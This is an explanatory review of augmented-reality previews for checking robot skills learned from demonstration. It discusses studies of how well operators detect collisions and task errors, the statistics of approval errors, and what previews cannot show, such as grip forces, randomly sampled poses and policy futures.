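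**Animation or trail.** An animation shows speed and timing, but the viewer has to be looking at the right part of the arm at the right moment. An elbow moving at 250 millimetres per second crosses a clamp 5 cm wide in a fifth of a second, while the teacher is probably watching the cup. Pausing and rewinding help. A trail shows the whole path at once, and she can study it for as long as she likes. The 2017 experiment used a trail of complete arm poses, coloured from light to dark blue to show the passage of time. But a long motion with many poses can fill the workspace with overlapping arms.

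**Whole arm or gripper.** Drawing only the gripper keeps the view clear. When ten people tried the first version of EVE, four complained that the life-size arm hid objects they needed to see. One of EVE's modes replaces the arm with a cylinder at the gripper's position, green when the gripper is open and red when it is closed. This suits a teacher judging where the cup goes. But Thoo and colleagues point out that an operator may need to see the whole robot to check for collisions. A picture of only the gripper would not show the elbow hitting the clamp, so our invented teacher would need both views.

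Luebbers and colleagues chose a headset because it leaves the hands free and helps users judge depth by showing each eye a slightly different image. A tablet shows both eyes the same picture. Four of the ten people who tried an early version of EVE, Wang and colleagues' system, had trouble telling where their hand was relative to the virtual arm. Wang and colleagues responded by drawing a green line on the table beneath the gripper, like a shadow, and by letting users walk around the scene with the device. But most people already own a phone, whereas headsets cost extra. Thoo and colleagues note that some headset users report discomfort and sickness, and they list depth perception as a problem for headsets too.

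A projector doesn't require the user to hold or wear anything, but it can only draw on surfaces, so it can show where the cup will land but not how high the robot's elbow will pass. Liu and colleagues note that fixed projectors and cameras also limit how far the user and the robot can move. In *Combining Interactive Spatial Augmented Reality with Head-Mounted Display*, Bambušek, Materna and colleagues use both a projector and a headset. They project controls onto a touch-sensitive table and use a HoloLens to show graphics in space.

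Much of the older research used the HoloLens, while the newer systems in the table mostly use Meta's Quest 3. The HoloLens has transparent lenses, so the user sees the room directly. The Quest 3 and Apple's Vision Pro film the room and show the video on screens inside the headset. A user who could judge a 2 cm gap with one kind of headset may not judge it equally well with the other. Moving an application to another headset also takes work. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues, for example, had to change how users interact with theirs for the Vision Pro. Ngui and colleagues built ERUPT on OpenXR, a programming interface that many current headsets support.

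**Real or virtual objects.** A preview can include virtual objects as well as a virtual arm. In *Train your robot in AR*, by Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues, users teach a robot with holographic kitchen items on an ordinary office table. *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality* (2023) describes a scene that mixes real and virtual objects. A fixed camera locates the real ones by their markers, and the headset reports where the virtual ones are. With ERUPT, a teacher could place a virtual block where she plans to bolt a taller clamp and check whether the planner can still get the arm past it. Thoo and colleagues let users save an entirely virtual workspace, so they can program a task elsewhere while the real robot keeps working.

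These additions bring back some of the modelling that AR was meant to avoid. Even drawing the virtual arm correctly requires some modelling. The real clamp should hide the virtual elbow when the elbow is behind it, which requires data on the clamp's shape and distance. The HoloLens gets a rough surface model by scanning the room. RAMPA uses a similar scan to warn the user when the virtual arm touches something. The warning covers only objects that haven't moved since the scan, so it could miss a bowl that somebody has moved, though the teacher would still see the real bowl.

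In 2020, Diehl and colleagues presented a tool that plays a simulation of the taught behaviour inside the real scene while describing the current action in words. They built three designs from different combinations of interface and display technology. In a study with 18 participants, they compared how well people detected errors with AR and with RViz, a standard program for viewing robots on a screen.

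Describing a robot's plan in words can reveal a fault that is hard to see in its motion. Liu and colleagues used 20 recorded human demonstrations to teach a robot to open ordinary bottles, then gave it medicine bottles with safety caps that open only when pressed down. Twisting a cap looks much the same on camera with or without pressing. The headset showed the robot's plan as a diagram of named steps (approach, grasp, twist, pull), so a user could see that "push" was missing and add it. But a label is reliable only if it is tied to what the arm actually does. If the software displays "pour into bowl" because somebody gave that name to the last part of the demonstration, it will display the same words when the arm pours onto the table.

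### Teaching and checking with the same device

In ARC-LfD, a person gives demonstrations by moving the real arm. In EVE and RAMPA, the user teaches a virtual arm, watches what it does and corrects it before a real robot moves.

EVE needs no robot while the user is teaching. She moves the virtual gripper with her hand or sets a series of points for it to pass through, and she can step back to an earlier point if she makes a mistake. Half of the ten people who tried the first version complained that it didn't show whether the arm had hit something. Collision-detection software would have needed a depth map of the room, which takes a lot of computing for an iPad. Wang and colleagues therefore added the transparent replay and left users to judge for themselves whether the arm would hit anything.

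Fourteen people then flipped a switch, sorted food and swept beans across a table, with ten attempts per task on each of four interfaces. An attempt succeeded if the person finished within three minutes without a collision. EVE had a higher success rate on all three tasks than the other interfaces, including guiding a real arm by hand. It scored 77.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and hand guiding scored 86.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

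The success rates are not fully comparable, because a collision is easier to detect with a real arm than with a virtual one. When a person guides a real arm into an obstacle, the arm stops or the obstacle falls over. For EVE, a researcher watched the virtual arm and judged whether it had touched a real object, and so could have missed a light contact. The success rates therefore depend partly on the same kind of visual judgement that the operator has to make.

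RAMPA goes a step further and previews what a model has learned, as well as what the user drew. It uses probabilistic movement primitives, which describe each coordinate of a motion as a weighted sum of fixed, overlapping curves:

y(t) = φ(t)ᵀw, with w drawn from a normal distribution N(μ, Σ).

Here φ(t) holds the heights of the curves at time t, and w holds their weights, 20 for each coordinate in the experiment. The software estimates μ and Σ from several demonstrations. If the user wants the arm to pass through a point, she puts a virtual cube there. The software narrows the distribution to weights whose path goes through or near the cube, and the virtual arm performs the resulting motion. She can place the cube just above the real obstacle, watch the motion, and only then send it to the real arm.

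Dogangun and colleagues compared RAMPA with hand guiding on a UR10 industrial arm, with 20 participants. Novices took an average of 19 seconds with RAMPA, and 92 seconds by hand, to demonstrate hooking a chain onto an object and lifting it. Nineteen of the 20 participants considered RAMPA safer. Models trained on either kind of demonstration produced motions about equally close to a reference motion. The study is good evidence that drawing in the air is a quick way to teach a heavy arm. It did not measure whether the preview helped people find faults, and the experimenter operated the gripper, so nobody could check a grasp.

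Other systems are designed more directly for checking demonstrations. In ARCADE, for example, a user wearing a HoloLens 2 provides and validates demonstrations with a digital twin of the robot, according to the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026).

None of this gives a full preview of a closed-loop policy, because the policy has not produced its later chunks yet. PHIL previews the current chunk while the real robot is running. Each chunk holds 30 actions at 20 per second, so the fingertip trails reach 1.5 seconds ahead. After ten actions, or half a second, the policy produces a new chunk and the robot drops the rest of the old one. If the operator dislikes what she sees, she holds down a trigger and steers the arm herself. The policy keeps predicting meanwhile, and she lets go when its trails look right again.

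Jiang and colleagues then retrain the policy to prefer her corrections to the motions she rejected. With five correction episodes per condition, one type of policy averaged 70.3% success on real tasks, compared with 44.0% when trained with HG-DAgger, an existing method of learning from human takeovers. A vision-language-action model averaged 76.9%, compared with 57.8% with HG-DAgger. Because PHIL changes the training as well as the display, these averages do not show how much the preview contributed.

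If successive chunks agree, an operator sees an error between 1 and 1.5 seconds before the robot would make it, because each new chunk adds half a second of motion at the far end of the trail. That is enough warning for somebody who takes three-quarters of a second to react. If the policy changes course between chunks, the error may lie in the first half second of the trail, and the operator will react too late. At 250 millimetres per second, the trail covers at most about 38 cm, so a teacher who watches the cup leave the table may not yet see where the arm will pour.

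## How well do people spot errors in a preview?

A preview helps only if the person watching it notices what is wrong. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* described the most detailed test of this, a HoloLens experiment, in 2017. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) reported it at greater length in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*. In 2026, Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues still cited the experiment as evidence that people can inspect a robot's planned motion in a headset. The best-known figures therefore come from the first HoloLens, which most recent systems no longer use.

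### Judging collisions with three displays

Rosen and colleagues asked 32 novices to decide whether the arm of a Baxter robot would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions with each of three displays. Half the motions hit the blocks, but the participants did not know this. The researchers arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any single viewpoint.

- Without a preview, participants watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.
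- On the monitor, they saw a model of the arm, a trail of its future poses and a cloud of points from a depth camera, and they changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard.
- In the headset, they saw the same trail above the real table and could walk around it.

The researchers first tried a looping animation, but people in early tests had to watch it several times before they could judge the whole motion.

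| | No preview | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Seconds per judgement | not comparable | 19.39 | 11.95 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| Felt able to predict collisions, from 1 to 7 | 4.06 | 3.38 | 5.28 |

Rosen and colleagues describe the headset as 15% more accurate than the monitor. That is a relative gain. Accuracy was 0.76 with the headset and 0.66 with the monitor, a difference of ten percentage points. Out of 14 motions, participants judged an average of 10.6 correctly with the headset, 9.2 with the monitor and 8.4 when watching the arm. Guessing would give 7 correct on average.

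Accuracy alone can mislead, because somebody who calls every motion a collision catches all the collisions and is still right half the time. The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates the ability to tell the two kinds of motion apart from a general tendency to say "collision":

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of colliding motions that the person calls collisions, and F is the share of harmless motions that she calls collisions. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the person who always says "collision", H equals F and d′ is 0. Someone who catches 84% of collisions and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless motions has a d′ of about 2.

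d′ was significantly higher with the headset than with the monitor or no preview. The monitor was not significantly better than no preview on either accuracy or d′, so a preview on a screen may not be a large improvement over keeping a hand on the stop button.

Participants did only slightly better than chance with the stop button, even though their only task was to stop the arm before it hit something. However, they had to decide while the arm was moving, so Rosen and colleagues consider this a less direct comparison. Participants also always did this part first, without practice.

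Half the participants used the monitor before the headset and half used it after, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall (67% and 68%). Practice therefore probably doesn't explain why participants scored higher with the headset than with the monitor, but it may have raised both scores, because everyone had already seen the arm begin all 14 motions.

The monitor was also at a disadvantage because a single depth camera cannot see behind a block, which left gaps in the scene on the screen. A complete digital twin might have done better. Headsets also don't always outperform screens in such comparisons. Rosen and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Santos and colleagues, which found broadly conflicting results across earlier studies. Santos and colleagues' own participants navigated a virtual space better, on average, on a desktop computer than with a headset.

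Participants differed a lot in how well they used the headset. Each judged only 14 motions, so even if all 32 had been equally able, chance would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, but the actual figure was 19. Some people must have been close to perfect, while others hardly did better than guessing. With the other two displays, the spread (14 and 12 points) was about what chance would produce. A workshop that wants to rely on an operator's judgment would do well to test that operator first on motions whose outcome is already known.

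Part of the remaining error came from the equipment. Participants complained that the virtual arm did not always line up with the real one, and the researchers noticed that the alignment drifted by several centimetres over long use. Drift of that size can make a collision look like a safe pass, or the reverse.

### From error rates to approved skills

How many of the skills a teacher approves will still be faulty depends on her two error rates and on how many skills were faulty before the check. Rosen and colleagues report overall accuracy but not the two error rates separately, so the following calculation assumes both were 24%. It also assumes that people judge faults in taught skills about as well as they judged collisions with blocks.

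Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 skills, of which 100 are faulty. She rejects 76 of the faulty skills and approves the other 24. She approves 684 of the 900 sound skills and rejects the other 216. So 3.4% of the 708 skills she approves are faulty, and 74% of the 292 she rejects are sound.

If every skill were approved, 10% would be faulty, so the preview removes about two-thirds of that risk. With the monitor's 66% accuracy, and again assuming equal error rates, 5.4% of approved skills would be faulty and 82% of rejections would be mistaken.

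Operators with the same 76% accuracy can also differ considerably in how cautious they are. The table varies only the operator's caution and holds accuracy at 76%, as measured when half the motions are faulty. As before, one skill in ten is faulty.

| Faulty skills she rejects | Sound skills she approves | Faulty skills among those approved | Sound skills among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 1.8% | 79% |
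| 76% | 76% | 3.4% | 74% |
| 62% | 90% | 4.5% | 59% |

Rosen and colleagues consider false alarms a serious drawback because they slow down people and robots working together. This makes sense if the arm hands over parts all day. If it is carrying a cup of acid, the first row is clearly better than the last, even though the operator in the first row rejects more than a third of the sound skills.

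The proportion of faulty skills matters even more. Half the skills in the experiment were faulty, and at that rate 24% of approved skills would be faulty. If only 1% of skills were faulty, 0.3% of approved skills would be faulty, but 97% of rejections would be mistaken.

A mistaken rejection can be quick to correct. The teacher can look again from another side, or hold a ruler between the clamp and the place where the virtual elbow passes. But if she rejects thirty skills and finds that twenty-two or more were fine, she could reasonably start to ignore her doubts, and might then accept a faulty skill.

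### Faults in what the robot does

A collision with a block is a fault in the robot's path, but many taught skills fail because the robot puts the right object in the wrong place or skips a step. Two studies from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden concern faults more like these.

The first study, by Diehl and colleagues, compared AR with RViz using 18 participants. In their abstract, they emphasise that AR is realistic and saves modelling work, but they don't link these advantages to a detection rate, so the advantages are not evidence that people catch more errors with AR.

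A later master's thesis supervised by Diehl, *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2* (Gad, 2024), does give a rate. Participants watched a virtual arm that was supposed to put a blue cube in a container and then stack a red cube on it. The cubes were real, so the virtual arm could not move them. Instead, coloured virtual slabs showed where each cube would have ended up. A line of text announced each action before it began, and participants could replay each one.

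Each person saw ten runs in random order. Three were sound, and the other seven had these faults:

- The arm took the cubes in the wrong order, so that blue ended up on top of red.
- It put the blue cube where the red one had been, instead of in the container.
- It opened the gripper early and dropped the blue cube short of its goal.
- It never closed the gripper, so both cubes stayed where they were.
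- It carried the blue cube to the wrong goal.
- It reached for the red cube in a place where the cube was not.
- Its plan left out the step of grasping the blue cube.

Gad reports that participants recognised the faulty runs 97% of the time and named the fault just as accurately. The thesis is useful as a trial of the method, but the 97% is weak evidence because only four people took part, giving 28 judgements of faulty runs in total. The figure also doesn't match any possible count exactly, since 27 correct answers would be 96.4% and 28 would be 100%. Even if the judgements were independent, 27 correct answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to nearly 100%.

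The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AR worked better than a screen or a paper plan. Gad writes that participants recognised the fault-free runs too, but the thesis gives no figure for these, so readers cannot check whether participants caught faults partly by rejecting too many runs.

There are good reasons to expect people to be better at spotting a misplaced cube than a collision, although we can't conclude this from the two percentages. Gad's participants had seen a correct run beforehand, and most of the faults left a cube visibly in the wrong place. Rosen's participants had to judge the gap between a virtual arm and a real block as quickly as they could. In the pouring example, the moved bowl resembles Gad's faults, and the elbow clipping the clamp resembles Rosen's collisions.

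The reversed stack was the hardest of the seven to spot. The run ended with two neatly stacked cubes, so participants noticed the mistake only when they replayed the actions and compared them with the text, which named the blue cube while the arm picked up the red one. Participants also replayed a correct run to see how a suspicious one differed from it.

In their review, Habibian and colleagues note that people who rate a robot's behaviour to train it find it difficult to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Some methods therefore have people choose the better of two motions. A teacher approving a single skill has to make an absolute judgement, but it may be worth playing the preview next to a recording of her own demonstration and looking for differences.

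### Checking what the robot believes

Sometimes the motion is wrong because the robot has misread the scene, for example by missing an object or confusing two of them. An operator who can see what the robot has recognised may catch this error before looking at any motion.

Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Happily Error After*, had 56 people correct such errors, once in a virtual-reality headset and once on a screen. Three toys lay in front of a real arm, and the software was set to leave one out of the virtual scene. Participants had to work out which toy was missing, add it, watch a virtual arm pick it up, and send the same movement to the real robot.

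In the practice trial, participants took an average of 81 seconds to add the missing toy with the headset and 35 seconds with the screen. Over the next three trials, they became faster with the headset but not with the screen. A person's first session with a headset therefore poorly predicts how they will do after a week.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. In the practice trial, people placed the virtual toy an average of 4 to 5 centimetres from the real one with either display. A teacher who corrects the position of a bowl by hand could easily introduce an error of that size. Detection was also easier in the study than it would be in practice, because one toy was missing every time and participants never had to decide whether there was an error.

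*Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) studied real errors. Thirty-one people showed Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, how they wanted six household objects arranged on a shelf. The robot then reported the arrangement it had recorded by speech, by a picture on the tablet, or by both. Twenty-three participants preferred the combination and seven preferred the picture alone. These preferences do not show which format helped people find the most errors.

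The researchers had not planned any failures, but participants caused them because they tended to complicate the arrangement to see what the robot could handle. The study describes these failures as productive because people learned from them what to expect of the system. A teacher could do the same in a preview, where a failure would be harmless, by moving the bowl to an awkward place.

Verbal explanations can also help. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied a robot that picked up and placed objects in a home. Non-experts were best at identifying a failure and its solution when the explanation described the context and the robot's past actions. Explanations that a model generated for an unfamiliar office worked as well as ones written by people. But in this line of research, as the Pepper study points out, the system has already detected the failure.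 A robot that has learned to pour in the wrong place detects no failure, so it has none to explain.

### What experts did with the same tools

Most of the people in these experiments were novices, but Ikeda and Szafir, in *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists* (2022), worked with 24 people who had built robotics projects. The participants programmed a small wheeled robot to find a printed code and drive up to it. To look for mistakes in their programs, eight used RViz, eight a flat view from above, and eight a HoloLens.

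Six of the eight RViz users finished the first task, as did five of the eight HoloLens users and four of the eight people with the flat view. Five in each group finished the second. The headset showed no visible advantage, but groups of eight are too small to rule out a fairly large one. The participants were also more familiar with RViz than with AR. Depth is also easier to judge for a wheeled robot moving across a floor than for an arm reaching over a clamp.

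Their comments are more informative than the completion rates. Eight of the 24 experts asked for a way to preview the robot's programmed route before it moved and to replay its earlier actions. One HoloLens user discovered that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. Another stood waiting for the robot to move while the computer screen behind them showed an error message. An operator viewing the workspace through a headset may miss warnings that appear anywhere else.

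Clutter was also a problem for one RViz user, who could not see the robot's current path because the old ones were still on the screen. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues compared four ways of displaying EVE's virtual robot, participants found the path history the most usable and enjoyable, though it was not significantly better in every respect. The comparison measured how much people liked each display, not how well they found faults with it.

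### What the check demands of the operator

Every preview shifts some of the checking from software to a person. That person has to know what the skill should do, pay attention each time, and trust the robot only as much as the evidence justifies.

**Knowing the task.** Phaijit, Sammut and Johal (2023), in *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration*, use a formal description of teaching that helps to explain why this is difficult. Let B be the set of situations that the skill should handle and R the set that the robot actually handles. The success of the teaching is then

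ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|,

the share of the intended situations in which the robot does the right thing. If the bowl may stand in any of ten places and the robot pours correctly in four of them, ε is 0.4.

The teacher cannot see R. She has to estimate it from the runs r that she has watched and from her own expectations Q:

R̃ = ω(r, Q),

where R̃ is her estimate and ω stands for however she interprets what she sees. If she watches one preview with the bowl in its usual place, and the virtual arm pours perfectly, she may conclude that the robot can handle all ten. With a human pupil this would often be a sensible guess, because she was once a pupil herself and knows how people generalise. Phaijit and colleagues argue that a teacher has no such experience to draw on with a robot, and that this leads her to misjudge what it has learned.

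She can also be wrong about B. Phaijit and colleagues point out that even experts commonly underestimate what a task involves, and novices do so more. A teacher who has never thought about a bowl with a narrow opening will not test for one, however good the display is.

Their remedies include showing the teacher simulated runs without moving the real robot, so that she sees more runs, and letting her set specific tests for the robot. They tested two kinds of interface change with 30 participants and report that the changes improved the robot's performance, teaching efficiency and people's understanding of what the robot had learned.

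Rosen's experiment doesn't show how well people judge previews over a whole shift. Participants rated judging motions in the headset as significantly less demanding than on the monitor, and no more demanding than watching the arm, but 14 judgements at 12 seconds each take less than three minutes. That is much the same demand as a teacher faces when approving one skill a week, but less than somebody faces when approving a new motion every few minutes all day.

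Errors are harder to spot when a policy controls the robot, because the preview keeps changing. PHIL, the system that shows the next 1.5 seconds of motion, replaces its fingertip trails every half-second. Rosen's participants needed 12 seconds to judge a single trail that stayed still. PHIL's successive trails overlap, so the operator doesn't have to start afresh each time, but she can hardly inspect each one as carefully.

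People may also not want to keep doing this kind of work. In the kitchen study *Train your robot in AR*, people taught a virtual robot over several sessions and could watch it play out its plan. The researchers found no significant changes between sessions. Few participants came back, which the researchers see as a challenge for the design of such systems. The low return rate is also a reason to doubt any safety case that assumes operators will inspect previews carefully for months.

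Many researchers present greater trust as a benefit of showing people what a robot has learned. *Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation using augmented reality* (2021) concerns a robot that learned to open medicine bottles. In the psychological experiments it reports, explanations drawn from the robot's step-by-step task model fostered more trust than other kinds of explanation. Habibian and colleagues also list increased trust among the benefits of telling teachers what a robot has learned.

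More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. An operator who comes to trust every skill more moves down the table of habits above, approving more sound skills but also more faulty ones. A good preview should raise her trust in the sound skills and lower it in the faulty ones, and a single average trust score cannot show whether that has happened.

How confident people feel is not a safe guide to how well they judge. Rosen's participants agreed most strongly that they could predict collisions with the headset, where they were in fact most accurate. But they rated themselves higher without a preview than with the monitor, although their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower. (Neither difference was statistically significant.)

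Over-reliance here means approving a skill without really checking it because the robot is usually right. Rosen's and Gad's experiments were not suited to detecting this because faults were too frequent for anyone to become complacent. Half of Rosen's motions and seven of Gad's ten runs were faulty. A teacher whose last fifty skills were all sound would probably check the fifty-first less carefully, and if so, the 24% error rate would understate hers. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show people long series of sound previews with an occasional faulty one.

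These errors also matter when deciding who is responsible for an accident. If a system records the operator's approval of each motion, it would be easy to blame her afterward. But Rosen's participants misjudged one motion in four, even though their only task was to look for collisions. If a careful person would miss the fault a quarter of the time, the operator's approval is weak evidence that the skill was safe, and missing the fault is weak evidence that she was careless. An employer who knows these error rates and still relies on approval alone is responsible for that decision.

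### The operator's knowledge of the intention

One argument for previews is that these figures measure people on a task better suited to software. Software with an accurate model of the scene can check for collisions, and fatigue doesn't affect it. The operator is needed because she knows what the skill is intended to do, and a simulator doesn't contain that information.

The reply is largely right. A collision checker would have found nothing wrong with Gad's reversed stack, and a test that checked only whether one cube stood on the other would have passed it. The participants rejected it because they knew which cube belonged on top. In the Pepper study, the correct shelf arrangement was the one the participant wanted, so only the participant could say whether the robot had recorded it properly.

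An interface can also help draw out intentions the teacher has not stated. In the kitchen study, after a participant showed the robot how to heat milk in a microwave, the robot asked whether the microwave could warm cola too. A similar question after the pouring demonstrations ("Should I follow the bowl if it moves?") would clarify what the demonstrations left ambiguous.

But the argument supports a narrower role for the operator than many previews give her. It justifies letting her judge whether the water should go into that bowl and whether the cup may pass over an open laptop on the way, but not relying on her eye alone to check that the elbow clears the clamp. It also assumes that the person in the headset taught the skill, or at least knows what the teacher wanted. If a colleague on the night shift has to approve the pour, and nobody has told him that the liquid is meant for the smaller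 of two bowls, he can't check whether the robot is pouring into the right one any better than the simulator can.

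## What can a preview not show?

A preview does not show some faults at all, so even an operator who never overlooked anything would approve some faulty skills. Detecting most of these faults requires a different kind of display or a measurement on the real equipment.

### Weight, friction and force

A virtual gripper that closes on a real cup passes through it. The coloured slabs that Gad used to mark the cubes' final positions could show that a cube never arrived, but not how firmly the fingers held it as they moved it.

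The alternative is to draw the object as well. Gad tried two ways of making a virtual arm hold a virtual cube. One used a physics engine to simulate the fingers pressing on the cube until friction held it. The other set the arm's joint angles directly. This meant removing the physics from the arm, so the fingers could no longer grip anything, and the software attached the cube to one finger pad when the gripper closed. The cube then followed the hand, though parts of the gripper overlapped it.

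Gad complained that the attached cube looked unrealistic, but attachment creates a worse problem for a teacher worried about a cup slipping. An attached cup never slips, however heavy it is and however weakly the fingers press, so the preview would show a perfect pour even when the real cup would slip. She needs to know which method her display uses before she relies on it for reassurance.

The physics version could show a slip only if somebody supplied the right mass, friction and finger force. Gad would ideally model only the robot, because every added object means more work for each new task. But without virtual cubes, Gad found it hard to tell in simulation whether the robot had grasped anything.

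A display could avoid animating the contact and show a safety factor instead. For a cup of mass m that two fingers hold with force N, while the arm accelerates upwards at a, the factor is

S = 2μN / [m(g + a)],

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. The cup slips when S falls below 1. With the figures used earlier (μ = 0.3, N = 5 newtons and a full cup of 400 grams), S is 0.76 when the arm is still. The empty cup has a factor of about 3. The software knows a from the planned motion, so it could colour the virtual cup red wherever S drops below, say, 1.5.

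The teacher would still have to provide the other numbers. She can measure the mass with a kitchen scale. To find 2μN directly, she can pull on the gripped cup with a luggage scale until it slides, then add the cup's weight to the reading. Skills that press, wipe or insert also need a test on the real equipment, because a real plug can jam even when a virtual one lines up perfectly with the real socket.

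### Skills that draw their poses at random

ARC-LfD, the headset system of Luebbers and colleagues, shows one randomly drawn pose for each keyframe. They say the display shows the waypoints that the robot will execute, but they also say that during execution the robot samples poses from the keyframes in order and plans motions between them. They do not say whether the software reuses the poses that the user approved, so the preview may not show the poses that the robot will run.

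Reusing the poses would not be enough anyway, because a motion planner can connect the same two poses by different paths. Rosen and colleagues used a planner with a random element, and they note that a user who asks for a new plan is very unlikely to see the same path twice. This is not a problem in their system, because the planner computes the whole path before the user looks at it, and the robot performs the path she approved.

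Any keyframe system could do the same by storing every joint angle of the approved motion and sending that file to the robot. This is easy to do and removes the problem completely for that motion, but the robot then repeats the same motion every time. If the teacher wants the software to pick new poses, she has to check a new preview.

If the software draws afresh for every run, each preview is only a sample. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of runs. The probability that at least one of n independent previews contains it is

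1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, one preview has a 5% chance of showing it, and ten previews have about a 40% chance of showing it at least once. The teacher needs 59 previews for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a fault that occurs in a fraction p of runs, she needs about 3/p previews to have the same chance, or 299 if the fault occurs in 1% of runs.

Rosen's participants took 12 seconds per motion. At that rate, 59 previews would take about 12 minutes and 299 would take an hour. These numbers also depend on her recognising the fault whenever it appears. If she recognises it only 76% of the time, her chance of catching it in each preview falls from 5% to 3.8%, and she needs 78 previews instead of 59.

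Rare faults can come from ordinary variation. Suppose the cup's tilt in each keyframe follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the water spills at 15 degrees in either direction because the arm is also accelerating. Each pose has about a 0.27% chance of exceeding that limit. If a run has ten keyframes and their tilts are independent, about 2.7% of runs contain such a pose. The teacher would need 111 previews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill, but a robot that pours 200 cups a week would spill about five.

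Showing the spread itself would be more efficient, and some learned models make this easy. In RAMPA's movement model, y(t) = φ(t)ᵀw, each coordinate has mean φ(t)ᵀμ and variance φ(t)ᵀΣφ(t) at time t, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the weights w. Software could draw a tube around the average path, extending two standard deviations on each side. If the tube touches the clamp, some runs probably will too.

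A tube can also understate the space the robot may pass through. At any given moment, about 95% of runs lie within two standard deviations of the mean in a given coordinate, but more than 5% of runs will leave that range at some point. A tube around the gripper's path also doesn't show where the elbow will go.

Software could instead sample a thousand motions, calculate the cup's tilt in each and show the teacher the one that tilts it most. If the fault occurs in 1% of runs, a thousand samples will almost certainly include it. Calculating tilt requires no model of the scene, but ranking the motions by the elbow's clearance requires the clamp's position. Somebody also has to decide what counts as worst. A display that ranks by tilt would not show a motion that swings over an open laptop if that motion kept the cup most level. The software could sensibly show a few random motions as well as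 the worst cases.

### Policies that react to camera images

Storing the approved motion doesn't work for a closed-loop policy, because every chunk of actions after the first depends on camera images that can't be recorded until the robot moves. A preview therefore needs a simulator, or a world model such as the one in *Ctrl-World* (2025), to supply substitute images.

Previewing a 20-second pour takes 25 chunks if the robot performs 20 actions per second and each chunk contains 16 actions. The policy computes the first chunk from a real camera image and the other 24 from predicted images, so an error in an early prediction can affect everything after it. The end of the preview is therefore based on much weaker evidence than the beginning, even though the virtual arm may look just as solid.

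A preview video can look realistic and still be wrong about what the robot's actions will do. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a world model has to capture how the scene changes in response to those actions, not merely generate plausible images.

Researchers already produce predictions that an operator could watch. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) predicts the results of a given series of actions from a single real image, without further camera input, and converts the prediction into ordinary pictures so that people can inspect it. In one example, the robot toggles a light switch and the predicted light goes on or off, which a preview that only draws the arm above a real table cannot show.

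In most of this work, though, software uses the predictions. *DreamDojo* (2026) generates a short video for each of several action sequences that policies propose. A separate model scores the videos, and the robot executes the sequence with the highest score. For the group of policies whose performance varied most, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single policy, but added some delay. A person also steered a virtual humanoid in real time with a virtual-reality controller, which suggests that the video can be generated fast enough for somebody to watch. But steering a virtual robot is a different task from judging whether a policy's plan is safe, and the success rates come from selection by software.

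*iMaC* (2026) calculates where the arm will be from the commanded joint motion and gives the world model pictures of the arm in those positions. It also supplies images, made from three-dimensional points on the robot and the scene, that describe the geometry relevant to contact. The method is meant for comparing versions of a policy, but it would suit a preview too, because geometry can place the arm accurately and the world model then has to predict only how the cup, the water and the bowl respond.

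Some newer policies predict the future as part of choosing actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a video model generates a possible future and an inverse dynamics model (a network that infers which actions would lead from one image to the next) turns it into robot actions. An interface could show the predicted images to an operator before the arm moves. According to the tutorial, however, errors in these images can carry over into the actions. The actions may also fail to produce the predicted future, so the robot's motion may differ from what the operator approved.

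Other designs pass the video model's internal features straight to the part that chooses actions, without ever producing a picture. The tutorial identifies the loss of an explicit visual plan as the main limitation of this approach, but speed is a reason to accept it. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026) adds a lightweight route that computes only actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes RynnVLA-001, which learns partly from video of people but generates no future images when it runs. If this trend continues, the fastest policies may be the hardest to preview, unless developers run a separate world model alongside them.

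*MolmoAct* (2025) comes closer to what a teacher needs, because its policy predicts a path that a user can redirect. The researchers gave the policy ambiguous instructions, such as "pick up the bowl" when there was more than one bowl. The policy chose a bowl and predicted a path to it. A user could then sketch a path to another bowl, and the robot followed the correction 75% of the time. Sketching worked better than further spoken or written instructions by a margin of 33%.

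A line showing the hand's planned path would reveal early that the robot was heading for the wrong bowl. It would be less useful for the elbow and the clamp, since it doesn't show the rest of the arm. And if one correction in four doesn't lead to the intended result, the path shows where the arm is meant to go, but doesn't guarantee that it will go there.

A preview could also show several futures. *Foresee* (2026) does something similar for tasks people do themselves, such as mixing cocktails. Its AR display adds generated video to the next instruction, and at two points in each task the user chooses between methods with different intermediate results. A robot preview might show what the policy would do with the bowl on the left, on the right, and missing. These would still be predictions, but the teacher would see whether the policy responds to the bowl at all.

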